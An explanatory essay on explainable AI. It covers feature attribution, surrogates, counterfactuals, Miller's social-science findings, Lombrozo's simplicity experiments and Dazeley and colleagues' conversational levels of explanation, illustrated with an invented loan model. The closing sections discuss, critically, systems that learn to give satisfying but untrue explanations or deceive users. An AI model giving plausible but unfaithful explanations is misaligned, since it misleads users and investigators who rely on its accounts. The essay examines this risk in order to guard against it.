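# From technical explanations of AI models to explanations people can use

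## What separates a technical explanation from one that a person can use?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into ways of showing why a model produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates today's models. In the 1970s and 1980s, a doctor could type "why?" into MYCIN, a medical expert system, and see the rule it was applying. Stumpf's lecture slides *Explainable AI* reprint one such exchange. Experts wrote MYCIN's rules by hand, but modern models learn from data, and their behaviour depends on numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, that no programmer chose. An explanation method therefore has to compute something about the model, such as a score for each input, a simpler stand-in model, or a similar past case. A raw explanation is this output before anyone decides how to show it.

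The person who receives a technical explanation, the explainee, usually has their own question, and the explanation may be correct without answering it.

### An invented loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the following model, made up for illustration, where income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.3 + 0.03 × (income − 60) − 0.02 × (debt − 20) + 0.10 × (years in job − 3)

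The average applicant earns £60,000, owes £20,000, has spent 3 years in the job and so scores 0.3. The bank declines anyone below zero. One applicant looks like this:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Contribution to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | £30,000 | £60,000 | −0.9 |
| Debt | £50,000 | £20,000 | −0.6 |
| Years in job | 7 | 3 | +0.4 |

Starting from 0.3, the contributions bring her to −0.8, and the bank declines her.

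The right-hand column is a feature attribution, and for this model it is exact. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, show that in a linear model with independent features each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. (They print the model's intercept as the starting point, which works only if the features average zero. Here the intercept is −1.4, and the sum comes out right only from the average score of 0.3.)

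Suppose the applicant asks why the bank turned her down but lent to a colleague on the same salary. The table contains nothing about the colleague. If she asks what to change before applying again, −0.9 measures her distance from an average earner rather than from approval. And if she thinks the bank shouldn't weigh debt so heavily, a breakdown of the arithmetic doesn't address her complaint.

### What the methods compute

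Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, records how far each one moves the prediction, and averages over every possible order. The order generally matters in a neural network, but not in the loan model, because its features don't interact. Lundberg and Lee prove that only this method of scoring meets three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes in a way that increases that feature's effect.

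The proof does not specify what "missing" means, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on a choice of this kind. Suppose the same loan applicant is instead compared with a group of younger borrowers (also invented) who average £35,000 in income, £10,000 in debt and 3 years in the job. The starting score is now −0.25, and the contributions become −0.15 for income, −0.8 for debt and +0.4 for years. The total is still −0.8. Both lists are true of the model, but the main reason for the refusal has switched from income to debt. On real models, different methods also produce different explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

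A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, gets the original model's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, with the nearest copies counting most. The linear model's weights serve as feature scores, so this kind of raw explanation overlaps with attribution. Other surrogates cover the whole model, such as a decision tree trained to reproduce its predictions. In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), Liao and Varshney warn that approximations leave out corner cases and may even be unfaithful to what the original model computes.

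Counterfactual explanations state what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. They hold every other variable constant and prefer the smallest change that would alter the output, but add that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some things about a person can't change. Several counterfactuals usually hold at once (for this hypothetical applicant, a debt of £10,000 would also have been enough). Counterfactuals describe how the decision depends on external facts and leave out the model's inner workings, so a bank could offer them without disclosing its model.

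Similar examples are a less precise kind of evidence. The method searches the training data for cases that resemble the present one and received the same output, so the bank might show the applicant three earlier applicants with low incomes and large debts whom the model also rejected. Someone must first define what counts as similar, and the applicant must still work out for herself which of the shared features mattered.

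Rules have the form "if these conditions hold, then this output". *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, includes a credit rule with five conditions for the "bad credit class", among them a checking account at or below 0.16 and savings at or below 0.33. A companion rule places the same person in the good class if the checking account exceeds 0.50. The logic is clear, but people don't know their bank balances as values like 0.16.

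Some technical findings describe what happens inside a network. Stumpf's slides illustrate one method, TCAV, with a network that labels a picture "zebra". Researchers collect pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, record the network's internal activations for both, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept "stripes". The researchers then measure how sensitive the zebra output is to movement in that direction. For language models, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes related research into what linguistic knowledge models encode, where they store it and how it develops from layer to layer. Such findings are about the network in general or some concept in it, and much work remains before anyone can apply them to one person's loan.

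### Derivation and presentation

All of these come from what Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) call derivation in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*. Derivation is the technical step that produces the raw explanation, and AI scientists and engineers typically do it. Presentation is the step of selecting, wording or drawing that explanation for a person, which the researchers would ideally leave to user-experience designers. For example, attention scores (the weights a network places on different words as it processes a text) can be shown as a column of numbers or as a heat map over the sentence.

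The way a model's output is presented can change what people take from it. Stumpf takes a model's confidence of 0.67341 in accepting an application and shows it first as "67% Accept / 33% Reject", then as a sentence that describes acceptance as a little more likely. The sentence is the easiest of the three to understand, but it is arguably wrong, since 67 to 33 is about two to one.

Putting an explanation into words can also add information that the technical version doesn't contain. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) presents one credit decision as SHAP scores, as a worded list and as a short narrative. In the narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. The narrative reads far better than the list, but SHAP scores contain no information about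 sequence, so the order of events comes only from the presentation.

In 2020, few researchers in language processing were giving this step much thought. Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed 50 papers from the main conferences of the preceding seven years. Of these, 29 used feature importance, and all 29 presented it as saliency, by highlighting or shading the high-scoring parts of the input. Another 8 used surrogate models. Only 4 of the 50 explained a model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

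That survey describes an earlier state of the field. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes a move since then from highlighted words towards free-text explanations and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. This blurs the older distinction, because a chain of thought is already in words and there may be no separate raw explanation to check the wording against. Feature scores are still used, though. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists SHAP, LIME and gradient-based methods as popular, and *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) finds that feature-level salience often remains the most tractable option when inputs are large.

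### Three yardsticks

Whether any of this works depends on what one measures, and studies in the field measure at least three different things.

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then justifies another model's decisions. Its training rewards text that resembles what people write, which doesn't guarantee that the text matches what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

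Explanation satisfaction is how good, complete or useful people say an explanation is, usually on a rating scale. Ratings are easy to collect, and they matter because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but they are weak evidence of anything beyond satisfaction. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* points out that when a system gets an answer wrong, the words highlighted to explain that answer can still fit it, which makes the error harder to spot.

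Understanding has to be tested, and one test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. Other studies measure task performance, such as whether people catch more of the model's mistakes with the explanation than without it. Sun calls this kind of practical benefit utility.

The loan model shows that people can rate an explanation highly even if it is not fully faithful to the model and does not help them predict its decisions. If the bank writes, "We declined you because your debts are too high," the applicant might rate the explanation highly because it is short and in her own terms. It is only partly faithful, because debt lowered her score by 0.6 while income lowered it by 0.9. If she then had to predict the decision for someone who earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and has 3 years in the job, she would predict approval, because the debt is unremarkable.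 The model gives 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and declines. The full table of contributions might have prevented this mistake if she had worked out what −0.9 was measured against.

### Explanations built for their builders

In *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) attributed the gap between technical and usable explanations to AI researchers building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. The title adapts that of a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who design for themselves. Miller and colleagues argued that AI researchers should draw on existing research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

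For evidence, they scanned the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 4 had evaluated their explanations with data from human behaviour, 10 had not, and 3 were surveys or position papers to which the question didn't apply. Their table shows that 4 papers cited relevant social science and 1 more built on it directly. The scan is light and only illustrative, as they acknowledge. They also accept that not every paper needs a human experiment, and they praise the work behind LIME, whose developers ran behavioural studies without drawing on social science.

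Later evidence mostly supports them. Liao and Varshney also observe that many methods arose mainly to help developers and researchers inspect models. *CafGa* (2025) introduces a tool for building feature attributions interactively. Users with machine-learning expertise generally found it easy, while novices had some difficulty because they first had to grasp new concepts.

Most papers on explainability don't test explanations on people, but estimates of the share that do vary widely. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a human study in 128 of the 18,254 explainability papers from their database search, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user test", and their search had no term that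 would catch "user study". Reviewers who read each paper in a sample found much higher shares. Danilevsky and colleagues found human evaluation in 9 of their 50 papers, and Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers in which about one in five had evaluated with actual users. Even these shares somewhat overstate how well the field tests its explanations, since many of the human studies Suh and colleagues found asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable.

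## What do people expect of an explanation?

Miller was one of the three critics who had urged AI researchers to read the social sciences. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation and drew four main findings. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect to hear one or two of the many causes. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. And they treat an explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes into account what the listener already believes.

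These findings describe how people explain things to each other, mostly accidents, illnesses and other people's behaviour. On their own, they don't show whether machines should explain things the same way.

### Why this rather than that?

Miller gives the example of someone asking why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner wonders why she didn't leave it closed, but a poor one if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either choice equally well. The event that happened is called the fact, the alternative the questioner has in mind is the foil, and an explanation that addresses both is contrastive.

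The philosopher Peter Lipton, who supplied these terms, held that a contrastive explanation must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. On his account, a good explanation gives a difference between the two cases and leaves out what they share.

The loan applicant might ask why the bank lent to a colleague on the same salary. Suppose the colleague owes £10,000 and has 8 years in the job, which gives a score of 0.3 − 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.1. Income is the largest number in the applicant's own table, but it lowers both scores by 0.9, so it doesn't explain the difference. Debt accounts for 0.8 of the 0.9 gap between the scores, so the bank could explain nearly all of it by telling the applicant that the colleague owes £40,000 less.

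Lipton thought contrastive questions were generally easier to answer than plain ones, because the explainer doesn't need to know every cause. But people often leave the foil unspoken, so a system has to ask for it or infer it, perhaps from what the person would normally have expected to happen. Assuming that "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not P?" doesn't make the question easier, because Lipton showed that answering it still requires all the causes of P.

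Experimental evidence supports the contrastive account. In a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon that Miller describes, participants who had to explain why a robot belonged to a category picked out the features that set the category apart, while participants who only described the robots listed more features. But the literature Miller reviews does not support his claim that people request only contrastive explanations. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom he cites, think that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want an unbroken causal chain, and that they ask contrastive questions mainly when something surprises them.

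### Which cause people mention

A foil rules out some causes but can still leave many. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident, and a later count found over 20 events and 30 causes in it. In one version, the victim, Mr Jones, drives home by an unusual route. In the other, he takes his normal route but leaves early. Participants imagined they were his family and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Each group changed the unusual detail in its own version, the route or the departure time, more often than the other group did. When participants took the side of the teenager who hit him, they more often changed something the teenager had done.

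*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) accounts for such choices with a rule from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré: people compare the event with the normal case and name whatever was abnormal. Suppose a train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, or if the rail had not been bent. If the train normally travels safely at that speed and with that load, people call the bent rail "the" cause and treat the speed and load as background. Deliberate acts can take priority even over abnormal events. Poison in the food explains a death until people discover that someone put it there on purpose, and then the attempted murder becomes the explanation.

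Cheng and Novick (1991) offer a different way of telling causes from background conditions, and report two experiments that test it against versions of the normality and conversational views. In their model, what matters is how much more probable the effect is when a factor is present than when it is absent:

P(effect, given the factor) − P(effect, given no factor)

A bent rail makes a crash much more likely, so it scores highly. If every train on the line travels at the same speed, there are no slower trains to compare them with, so speed can't stand out as a cause.

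This complicates Miller's third finding, that "probabilities probably don't matter". People may use probabilities to identify a cause without wanting to hear them in the explanation. Miller accepts that truth and likelihood matter, and his claim is about what to tell the listener. If the bank tells the applicant that it declines most people with her income, she can still ask why it declines them.

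### How much probability people give up for a simpler cause

In Thagard's Theory of Explanatory Coherence, the strength of a hypothesis depends on how well it fits with the evidence and with other hypotheses. The theory predicts that when several explanations account for the same facts, people will prefer the one that assumes less. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this in 1993 with a description of Cheryl, who is tired, has gained weight and has an upset stomach. Participants rated "Cheryl is pregnant" above an explanation that combined mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus.

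However, Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that the single cause, pregnancy, may also have been more probable. The rival explanation requires three separate things to all be true, and the product of participants' own estimates for those three was lower than their estimate for pregnancy.

Lombrozo's experiments separate simplicity from probability. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease causes both symptoms, while two other diseases each cause one of them. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

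In the second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. Lombrozo divided them into eight groups of 18 and varied the numbers between groups, so that the single disease ranged from fifteen times as probable as the pair to only a tenth as probable. The results for five of the groups were:

| Probability of one disease : two diseases | Students choosing one disease |
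| --- | --- |
| 15:1 | 94% |
| 9:10 | 89% |
| 2:3 | 61% |
| 1:2 | 67% |
| 1:10 | 39% |

Lombrozo estimates that the students behaved as though they gave the simpler explanation a fourfold advantage (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6) and then took the stated frequencies into account more or less correctly. A fourfold advantage changes odds of 1:2 to 4:2, which implies that 67% would choose the single disease, as they did. At 1:10 it implies 29%, somewhat below the observed 39%, though the percentages are rough because each group had only 18 students.

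This result fits neither coherence theory, which predicts that people will always choose the single disease, nor the view that people simply choose the most probable explanation. The result also depends on how clearly people can see the probabilities. In a final experiment, Lombrozo gave students the 2:3 case and told them directly how many aliens had both diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. Asking other students for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had much less effect, and 46% still chose the single disease.

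So people should prefer an explanation with few causes unless they can plainly see that more are needed. The strength of that preference depends on the causal structure. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found the strongest preference in cases like Treda's, where the causes have to account for two independent effects. The preference was modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure. A loan refusal is a single effect to which several features contribute, so it seems closer to the second case than to Treda's. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) suggests that preferences vary in this way because simple explanations are generally more probable before the data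 are considered, but complex ones often fit the data better.

### Finding the cause and then communicating it

Hilton divides explaining into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses the most likely cause of the event, then adapts the explanation to a particular question and listener. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in 1986. The diagnosis was that cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket, so they no longer sealed properly. This diagnosis supports two equally true answers. Someone asking about the shuttle's design should hear about the seals, and someone asking about the decision to launch should hear about the cold.

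The two stages resemble deriving and presenting a technical explanation. But tuning starts from someone's question, whereas a developer can chart feature scores before anyone has asked anything.

For the second stage, Hilton borrows a set of rules from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people normally expect each other to cooperate in conversation, and set out what this involves under four headings:

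- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly.

On this view, a good explanation is true and relevant to the question, tells the listener something new, and uses words the listener understands. Grice had doubts about the "no more" in the first rule, since extra information might only waste time. But he also noted that extra information can mislead, because listeners may assume it was included for a reason. If the bank sent the applicant scores for forty features, she could reasonably suppose that all forty had mattered.

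The rules can also conflict. When investigators knew only that something had gone wrong with Challenger's booster rocket, saying so was safe but not very useful. Each more precise explanation was more informative but also more likely to be wrong.

Hilton tested whether people judge the truth of an explanation separately from its relevance. In one scenario, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. Participants then learned that this was a routine factory test, which makes a fault in the glass seem a better explanation. They now rated the hammer blow as a less informative, less relevant and worse explanation, but their belief that it was true did not change significantly. In the other scenario, a factory worker blames his lung cancer on the factory. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, they became less confident that the factory was the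 cause. Hilton reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Still, people can evidently reject an explanation they believe is true, so a low rating for an AI explanation doesn't mean that people think it is false.

People who are good at reading a social situation may not find it easier to fit an explanation to the listener. *Attribution in conversational context* found that high self-monitors, people who adjust their behaviour closely to the company they are in, were no more likely than others to tailor explanations to what the questioner knew.

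### Reasons for choices, causes for accidents

In Bertram Malle's theory, which Miller considers the most complete account of how people explain behaviour, the explanation people give depends first on whether they think the behaviour was intentional. If they think it wasn't, they give causes. For example, a man fell because the floor was wet. If they think it was, they usually give reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires the person acted on. For example, a woman took the train because she wanted to read and thought the roads would be busy.

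Malle describes two other ways to explain an intentional act. One cites what led to the person's reasons, such as character, culture or unconscious motives. The other explains how the person managed to do it, for example through skill or a lucky opportunity.

Whether people see an act as intentional depends partly on what they think of the result. Joshua Knobe told participants about a company chairman who approves a programme to increase profits after hearing that it will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, which then occurs. 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally. In an otherwise identical story, the programme helps the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. If Malle is right, disapproval could lead people to look for reasons where they would otherwise have accepted a cause.

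Miller expects people to apply these ideas to machines as well. He relies on a 1944 experiment in which Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. He also cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people will expect AI systems to explain themselves in the terms people use for human behaviour. The film only weakly supports de Graaf and Malle's claim. Its shapes move like characters in a story, which a credit score doesn't, and people can attribute emotions to a shape without expecting it to explain itself.

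Malle's theory predicts that people will expect different kinds of explanation for different systems. A rescue robot that turns back halfway through a search looks as if it is acting on purpose, so people would expect to hear its goal and its assumptions about the building. The loan model has no goals of its own, so people would accept an explanation of what caused its output. But the bank's staff chose to use the model, and an applicant who objects to how heavily it weighs debt is asking for the staff's reasons.

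### Levels of explanation

James Overton's account of scientific explanation concerns the structure of explanations more than which ones people prefer. He distinguishes five levels, from the general to the particular: theories, models, kinds, entities and data. To be good, an explanation of something at one level must refer to at least one other level, and if it connects two levels, it must pass through all those in between. In Miller's illustration, an animal (an entity) has eight legs (data) because it is a spider (a kind), as described by a model of arthropods, which rests on a theory.

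This is in some tension with Grice's first rule, by which an explainer would skip any step the listener already knows. The two are easier to reconcile if a system must have Overton's path available and uses Grice's rules to decide how much of it to say. Miller imagines a user asking an image classifier why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle". The classifier answers that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, which is a question about what it learned in training. The system can't answer that from a record of the single classification, so its developers need to have kept a record of the learning too.

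Philosophical accounts also help explain why a complete technical explanation can still disappoint. Hempel and Oppenheim treated an explanation as a logical deduction of the event from general laws and particular facts. The loan formula, the cut-off at zero and the applicant's figures meet this standard because together they entail the refusal, but they don't answer her question about her colleague. Miller reports that most researchers have given up the deductive model as a theory of everyday explanation. David Lewis required only that an explanation provide some information about the event's causal history. His account allows partial answers but doesn't determine which part of that history to give.

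Daniel Dennett adds that "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because someone needed them to roll. Both senses can apply to an AI system, which has a mechanism and also a purpose that somebody gave it.

### Should machines explain things as people do?

Miller first says that human explanation is a good place to start, but later calls his main findings imperative for many applications of explainable AI. One objection to the stronger claim is that human preferences include biases, so a system built to satisfy those preferences could mislead people.

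Several of the experiments support the objection. In a third study by Lombrozo, 108 students watched individual aliens test positive or negative for each disease instead of reading the totals. When the single disease was half as probable as the pair, students who chose the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it. Students who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%. Lombrozo argues that choosing the simple explanation probably distorted the students' estimates, rather than distorted estimates leading them to choose it.

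Moral judgement can distort explanations too. Samland and Waldmann described a department where only administrative assistants may take pens from the cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one pen, and none are left. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the assistant's. An AI system that explained events this way would assign blame while appearing to report causes.

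Aiming to convince people also carries a risk. Miller suggests that when the goal is to generate trust or encourage some positive action, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. Such an explanation is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg considered the worst outcome, a plausible explanation that is unfaithful to the model.

A second objection is that a machine's decision may have no simple cause to report. Suppose a larger credit model uses 200 features and an applicant falls slightly short on 150 of them, losing 0.01 points for each. She loses 1.5 points in total, and the two causes people supposedly want would account for only 0.02 of that. Both would be true, but an applicant who took them for the explanation would badly misunderstand the decision.

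Miller argues that people will find contrastive explanations more intuitive and valuable because they seem disposed to think in contrasts. He is replying to the argument that causal chains in AI models are often shorter than those behind real-world events, so a system could simply show people the whole chain. Length, he says, isn't the only issue. His reply gives a reason to expect that contrastive explanations would satisfy people more, but it doesn't show that people would understand the model better.

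The best reply to both objections is that a listener's expectations affect what they understand whether or not the designer caters for them. If the bank sends all 200 scores, the applicant will still look for the one or two that mattered, compare herself with whomever she has in mind and wonder why the bank mentioned the rest. The bias remains when she makes the selection herself, and she knows less about the model than the bank does.

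The reply gives designers a reason to know what people expect, but it doesn't oblige them to satisfy every preference. Lombrozo's final experiment shows that designers have some room to depart from those preferences, since one clearly stated fact turned most students away from a simple but less probable explanation. Grice considered treating the rule against saying what one believes false as a precondition for his other rules, though he kept it on the same list. For the applicant with 150 small shortfalls, a short answer can still be honest: "No single factor decided this. You were slightly below the level we look for on 150 of 200 measures."

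## What does a strong explanation require?

An account of the inputs can cover everything that went into the loan model's decision, but a self-driving car's decision may also depend on its goal of reaching an exit, its prediction that a pedestrian will wait and a rule about who goes first. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, argue that an explanation of such a system should be able to include all of these.

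They describe most existing explanations as narrow, because each one interprets a single decision from the data behind it. A strong explanation can also draw on the system's goals and beliefs, its assumptions about what others intend, the behaviour others expect of it, and the way it arrived at the explanation. (The word "strong" appears in the abstract. The rest of the paper uses "Broad-XAI", meaning explanations that combine interpretations of several algorithms.)

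### Five kinds of explanation

Their main example is a self-driving car that fails to give way to a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. It comes from a real accident, in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Dazeley and colleagues list several explanations such a car might need to give, and each illustrates a different kind:

| Kind | What it explains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | How the system responded to what it perceived at that moment | The car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
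| Disposition | Which of its own goals, beliefs or memories motivated the decision | The car was staying in the right lane because its exit was near |
| Social | How its beliefs about someone's state of mind affected the decision | The car believed the person was giving way |
| Cultural | How other people's expectations of it affected the decision | The car had right of way and believed the person expected it to continue |
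| Meta | How the system produced or selected an explanation | How the car concluded that the person was giving way |

A "belief" here is a built-in or learned assumption about the environment, such as where an object is after the sensors no longer detect it. A "desire" is a programmed or learned aim. Neither word implies that the car is conscious.

The categories come from research on animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that raises the alarm whenever it sees a snake may simply be reacting. One that heads for a patch of bright colour because it wants fruit is acting on a desire. A zoo monkey that expects food when it sees its keeper carrying a bucket seems to attribute an intention to the keeper, though researchers disagree about whether it understands the keeper or only predicts what he will do.

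To apply these levels to machines, Dazeley and colleagues sketch a system with four components. The first, perception, extracts features from sensor data. The second holds the system's goals, beliefs and memories, which they call its *Merkwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. The third models nearby people, animals and machines. The fourth, behaviour, uses the other three to choose an action. Most of the five kinds of explanation describe how one component influenced another.

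Reactive explanations describe how a system's perception led to its behaviour. Feature scores, heat maps and many counterfactuals are reactive explanations, as is everything the bank could tell the loan applicant about the model itself. Dazeley and colleagues think this may be one of the most valuable levels, because the others build on it. They retell an urban legend about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks but had learned the direction of shadows, because someone had photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty scenes in the afternoon. A heat map would have shown that the classifier was relying on the shadows.

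Disposition explanations describe how goals, beliefs and memories affect behaviour. Suppose a robot takes the long way round a room because a vase stands at a narrow point on the direct route. To explain the detour fully, one has to know both that the robot perceived the vase and that it has a second goal, to avoid breaking things. This kind of explanation adds little when a system has one fixed goal. For example, a decision tree's only goal is to make a prediction, so there is little point in asking what motivated it.

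Social explanations are easy to confuse with reactive ones. A social explanation has to show how the car's prediction that the pedestrian would wait affected the car's behaviour. If the car explains only which of her movements led to that prediction, it has given a reactive explanation of its prediction model.

Cultural explanations concern the link between the system's model of other people and its own goals. When two people walk towards each other in Australia, each steps to the left and expects the other to do the same. An Australian who steps left in the United States may cause a collision. Drivers have similar expectations of cars. A car that always gave way might never get anywhere, and it would confuse drivers who expected it to take its turn.

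The boundary between the social and cultural levels is unclear even in the paper. One passage gives the car's belief that the pedestrian expected it to continue as an example of the cultural level, the highest. A later passage attributes the same belief to the link between the model of other people and behaviour, which defines the social level. This matters because the proposed conversation depends on knowing which level is higher.

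### Matching the levels to people's questions

Psychology textbooks often explain human behaviour at three levels: social and cultural influences at the top, then personal ones such as beliefs and personality, then biological ones. They start at the top and move down for more detail. Dazeley and colleagues assume that people will question a machine in the same order, but they build the machine's own levels from the bottom up because AI systems work mainly from data. Miller, by contrast, wanted the levels for AI to follow theories of human explanation.

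In conversation, the level of the explanation has to match the level of the question. A question at the social and cultural level gets a social or cultural explanation, a personal question gets a disposition explanation, and a biological question gets a reactive one. The last pairing is only an analogy, since a car has no biology. The nearest equivalent to a biological question is one such as "What did the vehicle perceive just before the collision?" After any answer, the person can ask for a meta-explanation.

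But the level of explanation someone wants is usually unclear from their question. Someone who asks "Why didn't the car give way to the pedestrian pushing a bicycle?" could reasonably receive any of the first four explanations in the table. Dazeley and colleagues therefore propose a conversation in three stages, which repeat as often as necessary.

1. **Interpret the question.** The system uses a model of the person asking, including what they already understand, to work out what they want to know. A passenger and an accident investigator might use the same words and need different answers.
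2. **Check the assumptions.** The question assumes that there was a pedestrian with a bicycle and that the car had detected her. If it hadn't, its beliefs about her intentions are irrelevant, and the system should go straight to a reactive explanation of what it did and didn't perceive.
3. **Answer from the highest relevant level.** If the assumptions are correct, the system starts with the highest level that played a part in the decision and that it hasn't yet explained. Here, it would say that the car had right of way and believed the pedestrian expected it to continue.

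The system then looks at how the person responds. If they ask whether the pedestrian showed any sign of giving way, or if they look confused, it moves to a lower level. If they ask why the car was in the right lane, it begins a new line of explanation. The process ends when the person understands and accepts the decision and has no more questions, which Dazeley and colleagues call quiescence. It can also end because the person rejects the explanation or gives up in frustration.

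### Why not give the whole answer at once?

The system could instead combine the levels and say that the car saw the pedestrian, wanted to stay in the right lane for its exit, believed she would give way and, since it had right of way, assumed she expected it to continue. Dazeley and colleagues reject this answer because people prefer explanations with few causes that fit what they already know. The combined version isn't adapted to the listener's knowledge and may include several causes that don't interest them.

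This argument is reasonable for a passenger with a passing question, but weaker for an investigator, who needs to know every cause and shouldn't have to find the right question to uncover each one. The psychological evidence is also less direct than it seems, because Lombrozo's participants chose between rival explanations, whereas the four parts of the car's answer could all be true together. Her results don't show whether people would rather hear the parts one at a time.

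Starting at the highest level can also keep a listener from learning all the reasons for an action. Dazeley and colleagues like the right-of-way answer because it also implies that the car had detected the pedestrian and predicted her behaviour. But the answer justifies what the car did as well as explaining it. A listener who accepts the justification may ask nothing more and never learn that the car was also trying to stay in its lane.

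### When people stop asking questions

Quiescence is supposed to combine understanding with acceptance. The system has to infer both from what people say and how they look. Somebody might stop asking questions because they understand, because they believe a false answer or because they are tired of asking. Dazeley and colleagues recognise the last possibility and cite research on measuring when a listener is satisfied, but they don't show how the car would tell these cases apart.

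They also warn that a system rewarded for satisfying its users may learn to give satisfying explanations whether or not they are true. Yet they describe their own conversational explanation as driven by a measure of this kind, quiescence, so it faces the same risk.

The real accident shows how serious this could be. Dazeley and colleagues cite US investigators' preliminary findings that the Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but emergency braking was not enabled, to reduce the risk of erratic driving.

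None of the sample explanations mentions the brakes. Dazeley and colleagues don't claim to explain that accident, and they accept that a crash may be caused by a mechanical fault or a wrong setting. But suppose a car with the same setting told an investigator that it had right of way and believed the pedestrian expected it to continue. The investigator might find this plausible, stop asking questions and never learn about the brakes. And as with the bank's choice of loan model, the reasons for that setting came from people, not the system.

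*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) sets a more demanding standard, requiring a practical explanation to be relevant to the purpose of the question, help the listener act in a more informed way and be at least approximately true. Telling a loan applicant that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" gives a reason without any insight, like telling a child "because I said so". The right-of-way answer is relevant to the investigator's question, but in this case it would misrepresent the cause and draw attention away from the setting that needs to change. Quiescence wouldn't reveal either problem.

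### Can a meta-explanation fix this?

Dazeley and colleagues propose meta-explanations, which would describe how a system produced and selected its answer. These are meant as a safeguard because a system may learn to please its users, deceive them on purpose (for example, when negotiating for a company), or simplify so much that it misleads them. A meta-explanation would play no part in the system's learning, memory or rewards, so Dazeley and colleagues expect it to be accurate, though possibly harder to understand.

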